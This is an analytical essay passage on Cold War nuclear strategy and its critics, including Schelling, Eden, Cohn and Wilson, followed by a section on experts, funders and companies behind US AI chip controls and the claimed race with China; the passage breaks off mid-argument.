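The comparison casts the United States as the policeman without first establishing who threatens whom. A Soviet general looking at the Strategic Air Command's bombers could have reversed the roles. But strategists could use the word without accepting those roles. Schelling's writing on surprise attack, for example, treats the two sides as symmetrical, each afraid that the other is about to shoot.

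Schelling reviewed Rapoport's book in 1964, and for the rest of his life he played down what game theory had contributed to strategy. He once told an interviewer that he had learned more about strategic behaviour from ancient Greek history and salesmanship than from game theory. This is a fair answer to critics who blamed game theory, but not to Rapoport's main point, because a strategist who doesn't use it still has to decide whose deaths count.

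### History and the particular opponent

In the autumn of 1971, Colin Gray, a young British strategist, published "What RAND Hath Wrought" in *Foreign Policy*. Bernard Brodie followed in the next issue with "Why Were We So (Strategically) Wrong?" Neither was a dove. Gray later co-wrote "Victory Is Possible", a 1980 article on nuclear war, and Brodie had worked on nuclear strategy since 1946.

Gray thought the strategists had built theories about a generic rational opponent, and that officials had then applied them to real countries as if they needed little change. Brodie blamed his colleagues' training. Most of the leading systems analysts were economists, and he thought they knew little diplomatic or military history, had little feeling for politics, and were too proud of their own discipline to notice these gaps. He saw the Vietnam War as the result.

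Gavin's *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026) supports this complaint in the most detail. Schelling and his colleagues feared that the weapons themselves might cause a war that neither government wanted, through a surprise attack or an accident. They based much of this fear on two historical cases. They believed that mobilisation timetables had dragged Europe into a war nobody chose in July 1914, and that Japan had attacked Pearl Harbor without warning in 1941.

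Most historians now think that European governments chose war in 1914 through a political process, and that railway timetables mattered less. Before Pearl Harbor, the Roosevelt administration had demanded that Japan give up its conquests in China and Southeast Asia, and both governments understood that this made war very likely. The Americans had expected an attack on the Philippines, so they were surprised by the target but not by the war. Gavin concludes that attacks unconnected to a political dispute are extremely rare.

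This weakens the case for expecting a Soviet attack during a calm period, which the Gaither panel had feared. It weakens Wohlstetter's advice about bomber bases less, because political warning does not guarantee that forces will be moved out of danger. Washington had known for months that war was likely, but the American fleet was still at Pearl Harbor when Japan attacked. Gavin also acknowledges that the fear was understandable in people who had lived through 1941 and had no satellites.

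The Berlin crisis of 1961 is a better example of strategists overlooking their opponent. Khrushchev wanted the Western powers out of West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany and which NATO could not defend with conventional forces. That July, Kennedy spent a weekend with a memorandum by Schelling that, according to McGeorge Bundy, made a "deep impression" on him. Schelling advised the government to plan for "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining". If the United States used nuclear weapons, he argued, it should choose targets to convey the risk of a general war and treat the destruction itself as incidental.

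Paul Nitze, then a senior Pentagon official, later called using nuclear weapons to send messages "a mug's game". He reasoned that if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might answer with six, and the Americans would then use twelve. Sooner or later, one side would stop sending messages and strike first in earnest.

The Berlin crisis eased after unspoken political bargains in 1963. The United States would keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union would stop pressing its demands on the city. Gavin thinks Soviet fear of a German bomb had arguably started the crisis. If he is right, an adviser would have found something to trade by asking what the Soviets feared, but not by asking how to signal resolve. Schelling's advice had a narrower purpose than Gavin's criticism suggests, though. He was writing about what to do if diplomacy failed and NATO was losing,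 and a government needs some plan for that.

Brodie's remedy was more history, but a historian can be as confident about an opponent's character as an economist is about an opponent's payoffs. Pipes, for example, was a historian of Russia, and his panel still misread the Soviet leadership.

By the end of the 1960s, the strategists' reputation was falling even among scholars who admired them. Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg's judgement that their thinking by then seemed "somehow out of touch with reality". Schelling himself was moving on to study housing segregation and, later, self-control.

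### Fixed rules in place of judgement

*How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013), by the historian Paul Erickson and five co-authors, traces the fault to the strategists' idea of rationality itself. The book distinguishes reason, which includes judging what a situation calls for and whether a rule fits it, from what it calls Cold War rationality. Cold War rationality means following explicit rules that give the same answer whoever applies them and that, ideally, a machine could apply. Many American social scientists of the period hoped such rules would be safer than the judgement of frightened leaders in a crisis.

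One of the book's examples is the Berlin airlift of 1948–49, when the Soviet Union closed the land routes to West Berlin and Western aircraft supplied the city. Air Force mathematicians, including George Dantzig, wanted to find the numbers of aircraft, crews and flights that would deliver the most cargo. They treated this as a problem in linear programming, a method for finding the best plan within fixed limits. The computers of the time could not handle the full problem, so the mathematicians used a simpler procedure that gave a workable plan but did not prove it was the best one.

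Rules suited the Berlin airlift because everybody agreed on the goal and could weigh the cargo. They help much less in deciding whether the city is worth a war. RAND's staff had learned from the failure of Paxson's bomber study that calculation can't choose the goal. The historians' criticism therefore applies better to the hopes of the period than to the daily work of RAND's more careful analysts.

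It also fits Schelling badly. He wrote that many attributes of rationality are "strategic disabilities in certain conflict situations", and used a house sale to show how a buyer can gain by giving up his freedom to choose. The buyer thinks a house is worth $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. He makes a binding bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, so he will certainly refuse it, and the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

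This tactic can't be a rule for everyone. If the seller has made a similar bet never to take less than $18,000, there is no sale, although both would have gained from one at $17,000. Between nuclear powers, the equivalent of a lost sale is war. Fontaine adds that Schelling first worked out the tactic for talks between the United States and its allies, who all wanted an agreement. An enemy may not want to negotiate at all, and for three years Hanoi did not respond to American bombing as a bargainer should.

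Mechanical rules also have a better record than the critics sometimes suggest. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty comparisons between experts and simple formulas, on questions such as which patients would recover, and the formulas nearly always did at least as well. But those formulas were built on many past cases with known results. The designers of the Vietnam hamlet scores had no such results and filled their tables with averaged guesses. Their scoring rules were as strict as the formulas Meehl reviewed, but nobody had evidence that they worked.

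### The fires that planners left out

An organisation can also go wrong by applying a good method to only part of a problem. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the political scientist Lynn Eden asked why American war planners spent decades calculating the blast damage from nuclear weapons but not the fire damage. The planners knew that nuclear weapons start fires. The fires at Hiroshima burned about 4.4 square miles.

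Eden's main example is a single 300-kiloton weapon exploding 1,500 feet above the ground near the Pentagon. The flash would start fires that would merge within tens of minutes into a mass fire reaching 3.5 to 4.6 miles from the centre. Blast strong enough to wreck ordinary houses would reach roughly 2 miles, so the fire would cover about three to five times as much area.

| | Radius | Area |
|---|---|---|
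| Blast that wrecks houses | 2 miles | 13 square miles |
| Mass fire, low estimate | 3.5 miles | 38 square miles |
| Mass fire, high estimate | 4.6 miles | 66 square miles |

The fire from a nuclear weapon destroys three to five times the area that its blast does. A planner who has to destroy 100 square miles of city will ask for eight weapons if he counts only blast, and for two or three if he also counts fire, assuming the areas the weapons destroy don't overlap. Leaving out fire therefore made each weapon look weaker than it was and made a large arsenal easier to justify.

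Eden traces the omission of fire to the Second World War, and does not think that anyone left it out to get more weapons. American air commanders preferred to destroy particular factories with high explosives, and their engineers learned to predict what blast would do to different kinds of building. After the war, the same kind of specialist wrote the handbooks for nuclear targeting, and the government paid for tests that improved the blast figures. The engineers who had predicted fire damage for the raids on Japanese cities came largely from the insurance business and had no comparable place in the post-war organisation. Nobody was funding work on fire prediction, which is partly why fire damage was still considered "unpredictable".

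In the 1980s a group around the physicist Harold Brode worked out a way to predict mass fires, but in the early 1990s the government stopped short of adopting it.

The planners had a reasonable case for leaving out fire when the target was a missile silo or a command bunker. Fire depends on clouds, rain, and what the buildings contain, so an officer who must be sure of destroying a target is wise to rely on blast and treat fire as a bonus. But when an official wants to know how many people a war would kill, the cautious estimate is the high one, which has to include fire. Blast predictions were uncertain too, but the military dealt with that by studying blast, and it could have studied fire the same way.

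RAND's strategists did not make this mistake themselves, but analysts who compared bombers and missiles by the targets they would destroy relied on the handbook for damage figures. They could run many optimistic and pessimistic cases without discovering that the handbook had left something out.

### Where "strategic stability" came from

RAND's best-known idea is that peace is safer when both sides can retaliate after any attack. Wilson disputes that this idea follows directly from the facts about missiles. In a 2019 article, he traced strategic stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first, to the economics Schelling had learned in the 1940s.

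Schelling introduced the idea in an April 1958 RAND paper about the fear of surprise attack. In his example, a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar on the stairs. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling first analysed such situations as a game, but halfway through the paper he switched to a model in which each side keeps adjusting its behaviour to the other's.

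In a simplified version, each government has a 1% chance of attacking for its own reasons, and adds half the chance it sees of the other attacking. Both settle at 2%, because 1 + ½ × 2 = 2. If a false alarm pushes one government up to 4%, the other moves to 3%, the first falls to 2.5%, the other falls to 2.25%, and both return toward 2%, so the relationship is stable. The relationship is unstable if each government instead adds 1.2 times the chance it sees, because the same alarm then takes them from 4% to 5.8%, 8% and 10.6% as each reacts to the other.

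Economists of Schelling's generation used the same reasoning about national income. If people spend half of every extra dollar they receive, one dollar of new investment leads to another 50 cents of income, then 25 cents, and the total settles at two dollars. If they spent more than they received, the total would never settle. Schelling published a textbook on such models in 1951.

Wilson's history counts against the claim that stability was the reason for RAND's advice, though it does not refute the strategists' calculations about retaliation. Wohlstetter's team had recommended protecting the bombers years before anyone at RAND called this stabilising. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), Wilson said that strategists often used stability to justify policies they preferred for other reasons. Schelling's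 own paper suggested that both sides might be safer without warning systems, because these could give false alarms. His colleagues at RAND kept using the word "stability", but they wanted better warning and ignored his suggestion.

The word "stability" could support very different positions. In 1956 the physicist C. W. Sherwin wrote that a "truly stable state" existed when his own country's cities and forces were safe and the enemy's were exposed. A Soviet reader would have called that American supremacy. According to a summary of Wilson's research at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, other early versions of the idea came from physics and from cybernetics, the study of self-correcting systems.

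Scholars still disagree about what strategic stability means. The Texas National Security Review published a roundtable, *Strategic Stability* (2026), on whether the idea can survive new technologies such as AI and cyber weapons. In their *Introduction*, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) say that stability exists when rivals deter each other and have no rational reason to escalate to nuclear use during a conflict. This is more demanding than the older definition. Europe in the 1970s was stable in the older sense, because both superpowers could retaliate after any first strike and so neither would have gained by starting a nuclear war out of the blue. It was unstable by Trinkunas and Lin's definition, because NATO planned to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing a conventional war there.

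Greitens (2026) points out in *The (Elusive) Search for Strategic Stability* that the concept of strategic stability belongs to a period with two main rivals. A third nuclear power complicates even the simple model above, because a warhead built to deter one rival also frightens the other.

Gavin's essay for the roundtable adds the strongest practical evidence. In the arms talks of the 1970s, American negotiators proposed tests of whether a weapon was stabilising, such as whether it was mobile and hard to destroy. The Soviet SS-20, a mobile missile aimed at Western Europe, did well on these tests, and so did the American Pershing II that NATO deployed in response. Yet the two missiles produced the last great superpower crisis of the Cold War, because West Europeans feared that the SS-20 would separate their defence from America's. Gavin also notes that relations improved in 1963, when the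 United States had overwhelming nuclear superiority, and broke down in the 1970s, after the two forces became roughly equal. He claims that politics mattered more than the balance of weapons, but not that equality caused the breakdown.

### The arms controllers and the weapons laboratories

In *Strange Stability*, Wilson criticizes the scientists who argued for arms control and helped bring about the treaties of 1972. Many people who accept the case against RAND make an exception for these scientists, who presented themselves as independent men restraining the military from the inside. Wilson, who calls them "R&D elites", found that many were closely tied to weapons contractors and military laboratories, and that they always argued for more research to make better weapons.

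In *Strange Stability*, a researcher's response to the book, Matias (2026) highlights Wilson's phrase for the resulting policy, "development without deployment". A scientist could advocate restraint by opposing the deployment of a new weapon while still supporting the research, which funded laboratories like his own.

Jerome Wiesner's record fits this description but does not prove it. He fought McNamara to stop the deployment of 600 extra Minuteman missiles, and he had helped write the Gaither report, which called for more weapons research. But he would not have tried to cut the contractors' largest missile order by more than half if he had wanted only to please them.

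Wilson's harshest charge is that the arms controllers' argument against disarmament was very convenient for the organisations they represented. They called disarmament utopian and dangerous, saying that nobody could verify it and that if all countries gave up nuclear weapons, the first to rebuild them would have a huge advantage. The argument was convenient, but it might still be correct, so it has to be judged on its merits. The conflict of interest is a reason to examine it more closely, particularly since Wilson says that many of the ties were hidden from the public.

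Publishers Weekly's review of *Strange Stability* says the book shows that scientists "had a financial incentive to escalate the arms race", which makes greed sound like the explanation. In the Harvard interview, Wilson said that some of them served the forces they opposed "sometimes without realizing they were doing it". Unwitting service is harder to prove than greed and harder for an adviser to guard against.

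### What explicit analysis let opponents check

Enthoven and his former deputy Wayne Smith gave the fullest defence of systems analysis in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). They argued that an analyst should set out his data, assumptions and reasoning so openly that anyone who disagrees can find the exact step they reject. Before McNamara, officers usually defended their requests by appealing to experience and rank, which outsiders can't check.

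The nuclear war plan that took effect in 1961 called for attacks on China along with the Soviet Union, whether or not China had joined the war. The planners had made a moral choice about the lives of a vast number of Chinese people, which could go unexamined because it appeared in the plan as a list of targets. General David Shoup, who commanded the Marines, objected when he heard the plan, so a military officer could see the problem without a computer. But civilians, including Ellsberg, redrafted the guidance that year so that a president could hold back the attack on China.

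Several of the critics also depended on the openness that Enthoven praised. Green could attack Kahn's assumptions about survivors because Kahn had printed them. Dell and Querubin could test the effects of bombing Vietnamese hamlets more than forty years later because the designers of the scores had written down every step. Nobody could examine General LeMay's belief that he would know in time when the Soviets were about to attack until Sprague questioned him, because LeMay had kept it to himself.

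The defence has two weak points. First, writing down an assumption does not make it testable. An analyst can state a 2% yearly chance of nuclear war as clearly as the price of a missile, but he can look up only the price. Second, opponents can check only what they are allowed to see. RAND gave much of its advice in confidence, and the intelligence behind it was even more secret. During the 1960s the armed services hired their own systems analysts, who could dispute McNamara's numbers with their own, but critics outside the government, such as Rapoport and Green, had to work from what the strategists chose to publish.

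## Carol Cohn and the feminist critique of nuclear strategy

Carol Cohn, a feminist scholar, spent a year among nuclear strategists in the mid-1980s, whereas Rapoport and Green had to judge them by their publications. She learned the strategists' vocabulary and noticed that the better she spoke it, the less she thought about the people the weapons would kill. Her account is good evidence of how these experts talked and how a newcomer comes to talk the same way, but much weaker evidence that the talk changed what governments did.

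### A year at the Center

In the summer of 1984 Cohn attended a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons, strategy and arms control for 48 college teachers, ten of them women. It was taught by defense intellectuals, some of whom liked to mention what they had told John Kennedy. The university then offered her a place at its centre on defense technology and arms control, which she calls only "the Center".

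In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, Cohn (1987) describes herself as a participant observer, someone who studies a group by taking part in it. She went to lectures, talked with analysts, and interviewed graduate students at the beginning, middle and end of their training. She also collected phrases from weapons advertisements, military briefings and the telegrams of the physicists who built the first bombs.

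Cohn did not count how often people used each phrase or compare the Center with another workplace, and she left most of the speakers unnamed. Her examples therefore show that people said such things openly and without embarrassment, but not how common each expression was. She liked many of the men and credited them with unusual "charm, humor, intelligence, concern, and decency". She was puzzled by how such men could calmly discuss nuclear war all day.

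### Clean bombs and Christmas trees

Cohn coined the term "technostrategic" for the strategists' language because she thought it came from technical methods, such as systems analysis and game theory, as much as from politics. She makes several claims about that language, some of which could be true even if others are false.

Cohn argues that euphemism and abstraction keep the victims out of sight. A "clean bomb" gets most of its energy from nuclear fusion, so it releases more energy as blast and less as radiation. The name implies that only the radiation is objectionable, though the blast also kills people. A "surgically clean" strike is one that supposedly destroys missiles or command posts and little else. Cohn cites government estimates that such a strike would kill between 2 million and 50 million people. One of the estimates came from the Defense Department, so the phrase did not hide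 the deaths from anyone who looked them up, but it let people discuss the strike without doing so.

She also thinks that sexual and domestic images make the weapons familiar. On a tour of a nuclear submarine, an officer asked visitors if they wanted to put their hands through a hole and "pat the missile". Crews on Trident submarines called the missile compartment "the Christmas tree farm". Cohn reads the patting as a gesture of sexual possession, and also as one that makes the missile seem harmless, because people pat small children and dogs.

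Cohn warns against inferring anyone's motives from such images, because they come from the wider culture. She is less careful when she suggests that talk of the bomb as a baby reveals men's wish to take over women's power to give life. In *Reading Carol Cohn in Tehran*, a lecture on her article, the political scientist Paul Musgrave calls this part more speculative, since a reader has to accept a good deal of Freud to believe it.

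Sometimes the jokes also made a serious point. One lecturer said scornfully that the United States was sending new missiles to Western Europe only "so that our allies can pat them". Cohn lists this as another case of patting, but the lecturer was also claiming that the missiles were meant to reassure West European governments. Gavin's account of the same dispute gives that claim some support.

### Missiles left over

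Cohn's most important claim is that technostrategic language takes weapons, not people, as its point of reference. Her main example is a 1985 magazine article in which the columnist Charles Krauthammer imagined that both superpowers had switched to single-warhead missiles. An attacker needs about two warheads to destroy one silo, so it would use up two missiles for each one it destroyed. Krauthammer concluded that "the aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed."

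Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and the defender does not fire before the attack arrives.

| Warheads on each missile | Missiles the attacker fires | Attacker's missiles left | Defender's missiles left | Warheads exploded on the defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 | 0 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Ten | 200 | 800 | 0 | 2,000 |

If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker ends up with no missiles and the defender with 500, which is why Krauthammer called the attacker "worse off". But a thousand warheads have exploded in the defender's country and none in the attacker's. Cohn understood Krauthammer's sentence only when she realised that its real subject was the missiles.

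A strategist could reply that the defender's 500 missiles matter because they can destroy the attacker's cities, so counting missiles is an indirect way of counting people. RAND wanted a second-strike force for this reason. The reply is fair, but it doesn't answer Cohn's other objection. Analysts said a government had an "incentive" to strike whenever it would end up with more missiles than its enemy, without asking what it would want from the war. A government that finished with 800 missiles to none would still have needed a reason to start the war, and would still face the other side's submarines.

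Cohn overstates her case when she writes that the language offers no way to talk about human death. Bernard Brodie and Herman Kahn both estimated deaths in the millions, but they did not describe what happened to the victims. Cohn makes this narrower point well by setting two passages about the aftermath of a nuclear attack side by side. One, based on survivors' memories of the atomic bomb, describes screaming figures without hair or faces. In the other, a general thinking about how to go on fighting discusses keeping communications working in a "nuclear environment".

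### Learning to speak it

Much of Cohn's remaining evidence comes from her own experience. The jargon startled her at first, but then she began to enjoy it. Knowing words like "slick'em", for a submarine-launched cruise missile (SLCM), made her feel like an insider. As she used the jargon more, nuclear war frightened her less.

At one point Cohn decided to ask her questions in ordinary English. Even when her questions were well informed, the men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded, so she soon gave up. When she spoke of "escalation dominance" and "preemptive strikes", they gave her long, detailed answers, but she could no longer say what she had come to say. Anyone who used the word "peace" sounded like an activist, and the nearest respectable term was "strategic stability", which referred to weapons.

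Cohn's thinking changed too. She could talk about nuclear weapons for days without remembering the people they would burn. She would get excited about a new military argument for promising never to use nuclear weapons first, and why it was better than the old one. A day or two later she would be appalled that she had looked for military reasons, as though the moral ones were not enough.

A defense intellectual had advised Cohn to learn the technical terms and "decide whether it's relevant later", but she argues that learning them changes how a person judges. She found herself comparing one arms control proposal with another and forgetting for a while that both assumed the United States should keep some nuclear weapons.

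Cohn opposed nuclear weapons when she arrived and did not want learning the defense intellectuals' language to suppress her objections, which makes her testimony more believable. But she is one person, and she recovered enough of her old view to write the article. Her experience shows that learning the language can suppress an objection for a time. Her interviews with students might have shown how often the effect is permanent, but she reports very little of what they told her.

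### Calling people wimps

In a later essay, *Wars, Wimps, and Women*, Cohn (1993) rejected the idea that "missile envy" is enough to explain the arms race. She could explain much of the men's behaviour without referring to gender, but she examined how ideas about manliness still affect what people can say about war.

In *The Limiting Language of Nuclear Strategists*, Cheryl Rofer, who worked as a chemist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory for 35 years, retells two stories from Cohn's essay. In one, a physicist points out that his colleagues are talking about "only" 30 million deaths in a nuclear war, and they shame him for it. In the other, Cohn's team refuses to use its nuclear weapons in a war game, and someone calls her a wimp. She had political and military reasons for her choices as well as moral ones, but after the insult, she wrote, "all of it just disappeared".

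The physicist's story corrects the 1987 article in one respect. His colleagues could use their language to discuss human deaths, and were doing so, but they would not accept a reaction to how many there were.

The shaming also worked on a man, which fits Cohn's view of gender as a set of ideas that anyone can apply to anyone. In a later essay, Cohn lists some of these ideas, such as the beliefs that vulnerability invites attack and that fear of violence is cowardly. She argues that they make some policies look sensible and others too unrealistic to consider.

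### From talk to decisions

Cohn's 1987 article gives two different accounts of how much defense intellectuals' language matters. Early on, she writes that it "both reflects and shapes" American nuclear strategy. Near the end, she says that it far more often justifies outcomes that "have occurred for utterly different reasons". The later view is close to that of Bruce Kuklick, who thought that foreign-policy intellectuals mostly supplied reasons for what politicians had already decided. If that view is correct, the language did harm by making decisions harder to challenge, and a critic who learns it in order to influence policy may be answering arguments that nobody acted on.

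Cohn's observations could not settle whether the language people used shaped nuclear policy, because the Center was a place for teaching and research. She does not trace any policy decision back to that language.

One of Cohn's observations does match a documented mistake. Military analysts said they had to plan for what the Soviet Union could do, because nobody could be sure what it intended. Cohn noticed that people who ask only what an opponent can do soon assume that he means to do it. People misread the 1957 missile estimates this way. But the mistake didn't require jargon, since Defense Secretary McElroy spread it with the ordinary word "could".

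If euphemism made nuclear war easier to plan, people who spoke bluntly should have been more cautious, but only some were. Eisenhower answered the Gaither panel by talking about bulldozers and bodies, and committed himself to little of its programme. But Curtis LeMay said plainly that he would strike first, and Kahn wrote about mass death more frankly than almost anyone. Musgrave adds that presidents now threaten on social media to end civilisation, which is far cruder than anything Cohn heard from her lecturers.

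There is more evidence that the fear of looking weak affected actual decisions. Rofer cites Kennedy, who hid his agreement to remove American missiles from Turkey at the end of the Cuban missile crisis. She argues that his opponents could have called the agreement weak or feminine. John McNaughton described 70% of the American purpose in Vietnam as avoiding a humiliating defeat. Both men clearly cared about humiliation, but neither case shows that ideas about manliness were decisive, since a government can also want to protect its reputation because of allies or elections.

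In *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited*, Colleen Larkin (2025) still lists as an open question whether sanitised language makes leaders more willing to use nuclear weapons. A researcher could test part of this by describing the same strike to two groups of officials and comparing how many in each group approved it. One group would read about "collateral damage" and the other about how many people would die and how.

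### Jargon, ambition and gender

Every profession has words that sound cold to outsiders. Time's *What the Physicist Saw* quotes a woman named Wood, who designed nuclear warheads, as saying that if the military wanted two megatons, "I give 'em two". She sounds like an engineer discussing any other product. Larkin, who studies nuclear strategy, points out that all fields have an insider language and that most people in hers want to prevent nuclear war. Perhaps Cohn would have felt just as lost among surgeons or insurers, and then just as pleased with herself for learning their language.

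The comparison with surgeons explains a lot, but surgeons learn whether their patients survive. Strategists have never seen a war between two nuclear-armed countries in which nuclear weapons were used, so they can't check their vocabulary against outcomes in the same way. Cohn points out that "limited nuclear war", which sounds like a known kind of event, assumes that leaders stay calm, that they know exactly which weapons have hit which targets, and that communications still work. People can use the phrase fluently for decades without learning whether these assumptions are true.

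Cohn's attempt to speak plain English is the closest the article comes to an experiment, and the result fits an explanation based on jargon better than one based on her sex. The men took her seriously only when she used their vocabulary, though she was a woman either way. A man who asked questions in plain English might have met the same contempt, but no man tried it, so she can't rule out that they would have been more patient with him.

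Musgrave thinks people change because they want power and want to belong to the group that has it, and that their language changes as a result. Cohn's own description of the workshop supports him, since the organisers paid the teachers a large fee, gave them luxurious rooms, and seated them at lunch beside prominent politicians. If he is right, a new vocabulary would change little. Cohn partly agrees, since she doubts that planners would think very differently if they had to say "mass murder". Musgrave also suspects that people who campaign to abolish nuclear weapons develop a jargon that raises their own standing.

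He describes the article as one person's experience of one small, American part of the nuclear world. Russian, Israeli or Pakistani strategists may talk quite differently. Cohn (2006) writes in *Motives and methods* that her first year led her to a much larger study of gender in American national security, at many sites. Such work is still fairly rare. Wright (2022), in *Critical Ethnography in National Security Institutions*, notes that researchers have used ethnographic methods less in security institutions than in other political ones, and that observers there face practical and ethical problems.

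### Women among the strategists

RAND's well-known strategists were nearly all men. The main exception was Roberta Wohlstetter, who argued that the United States had missed the signals of the Pearl Harbor attack amid a mass of irrelevant information. She worked within the other strategists' way of thinking. She studied surprise attack, which they feared most, and Gavin thinks they feared it too much.

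The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gives later examples of women who supported forceful policies, including Margaret Thatcher, Madeleine Albright and Condoleezza Rice. According to *Might Feminism Revive Arms Control*, a 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that among the American public, women were at least as willing as men to support a nuclear strike on Iran. By early 2022 women ran the US Department of Energy and its agency that makes nuclear warheads, and a woman at the Pentagon was in charge of modernising the arsenal.

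None of this refutes Cohn, who wrote that the language affects men and women, hawks and doves. As the Bulletin explains, feminists such as Cohn treat gender partly as a system of symbols, so a woman can adopt a "masculine" ideology. But this explanation makes the theory harder to test, because if a dovish woman and a hawkish woman both fit it, neither is evidence against it. A fairer test would measure whether people drop an argument more often after someone calls it soft than after someone calls it mistaken.

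Keeping women out may still have made the advice worse. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, speaks of a "consensual straitjacket" in nuclear policy. New America's *The Consensual Straitjacket* (2019) uses her phrase to describe how the difficulties of being a woman in the field and of holding unusual views combine to discourage new ideas. Its case for a more diverse field rests partly on research from business, banking and peacekeeping.

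Nobody knows what RAND would have advised with more women on its staff. On Vietnam, at least, the government had dissenters. George Ball argued to Johnson for withdrawal, and Johnson rejected his advice. More women might have meant more people willing to raise such objections, but these would have changed policy only if officials had accepted them.

Alexis Schlotterback, an analyst at the National Institute for Deterrence Studies, argues in Global Security Review's *Yes, You Can Be a Feminist and Still Support Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that Cohn criticises deterrence without offering anything to replace it. She is right about this, since Cohn ends by calling for "alternative visions" of the future but does not supply one. Schlotterback also argues that patriarchy can't explain why a war starts at a particular moment, because it exists in peaceful countries too. The point about timing is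 sound, but it counts against feminist theories of war more than against a study of how experts talk. Schlotterback is less convincing when she credits deterrence with preventing nuclear war since 1945, because luck could have produced the same record.

### Larkin's experience thirty years later

Larkin first read Cohn's article in 2016, as a student at Wellesley, a women's college. She took its warning about the language partly as a dare and set out to master it. Years later she caught herself losing patience with newcomers, many of them women, who recoiled from the jargon and fell silent in meetings. She now thinks that recoiling is the normal response and that her irritation came from her training. Her experience closely repeated Cohn's, even though she had read Cohn's warning.

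She finds that much of the vocabulary has survived, including "limited" nuclear war and "stability", and that people still struggle to say what either would mean in practice. Scholars of nuclear politics praise the article and assign it to their students, but mostly don't use its approach in their own research. The world around the experts has changed more. Pakistan and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons, and arms control agreements have lapsed. The public also thinks about nuclear war less than it did in 1984, so outsiders question the experts less often.

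Larkin has also become more sympathetic to policymakers, whom she sees as ordinary people dealing with an extraordinary technology. She once watched nuclear policy professionals come close to a fistfight over the morality of killing civilians in a "limited" exchange. Cohn had found that experts dismissed such questions as unprofessional. One quarrel doesn't prove that the field has changed, but these professionals were fluent in its language and still argued about whether killing civilians was moral.

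## AI experts, chip controls and the claimed race with China, 2017 to 2026

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. A small group of policy experts had helped prepare the rules, and at least one of them had studied how humanity might be destroyed. Officials came to justify the rules by arguing that the US was in a race with China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. On this view, the country that builds AGI first may dominate the other permanently.

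Talk of a race mixes two claims. The first is that Chinese AI models are close behind American ones, which anyone can check by testing them. The second is that the Chinese state is running a crash programme to build AGI before the United States does. Like the belief behind the missile gap, this is a claim about what a secretive government wants. The first claim does not prove the second, because a Chinese company can match an American model without such a programme.

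### From a Chinese plan to American controls

In 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, dates American fears of losing an AI race to that year. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that paid for some of the work the article criticises. The article draws on research by its author with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others, one of them Transformer's editor.

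American companies soon cited the Chinese threat when seeking government money or opposing restrictions. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, at a Senate hearing on Facebook's handling of its users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

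Military contractors made similar arguments. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. The department's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. These companies gained from the alarm, but that doesn't prove they were wrong or insincere.

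The National Security Commission on AI, set up by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, gave the idea official standing. In 2021 the commission warned that the United States was underprepared for Chinese competition. It recommended five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Many of its members came from the industry that would receive the money. The US government tightened the controls in October 2022.

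### The experts who wanted the controls

According to Transformer's summary of a WIRED report, the main work on the controls was done by several people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Jason Matheny, who had studied threats to human survival at Oxford, founded CSET, served on Schmidt's commission and worked in the Biden White House before becoming president of RAND in July 2022. Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who had also been at CSET, advised the White House on technology.

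Open Philanthropy funded CSET and RAND. It also helped fund the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Its money came largely from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and one of its main concerns was global catastrophe.

The people who developed the chip controls outside the government then helped carry them out, which is better evidence of influence than anyone has found for Schelling and the bombing of North Vietnam. But they were asking for something many officials already wanted. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. The experts may have mattered most in choosing chips as the way to put pressure on China.

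Most companies had different aims from the experts at CSET and RAND, who had no chips to sell and no AI safety bill to defeat. Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, wanted to sell them to China and called the controls misguided. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models. According to the website, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

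The two groups overlap at Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned of catastrophic risks and called for tighter chip controls, which also hold back his Chinese competitors. Open Philanthropy had close links with Anthropic, and one of the foundation's founders joined the company's staff in 2025. The foundation had earlier given OpenAI $30 million. Readers can't assume the experts were disinterested just because they worked for non-profit organisations, though their links to AI companies don't make their advice wrong.

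### Decisive strategic advantage

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a more ambitious argument spread among senior officials. They began to talk about a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to give its holder lasting dominance. The argument runs roughly as follows:

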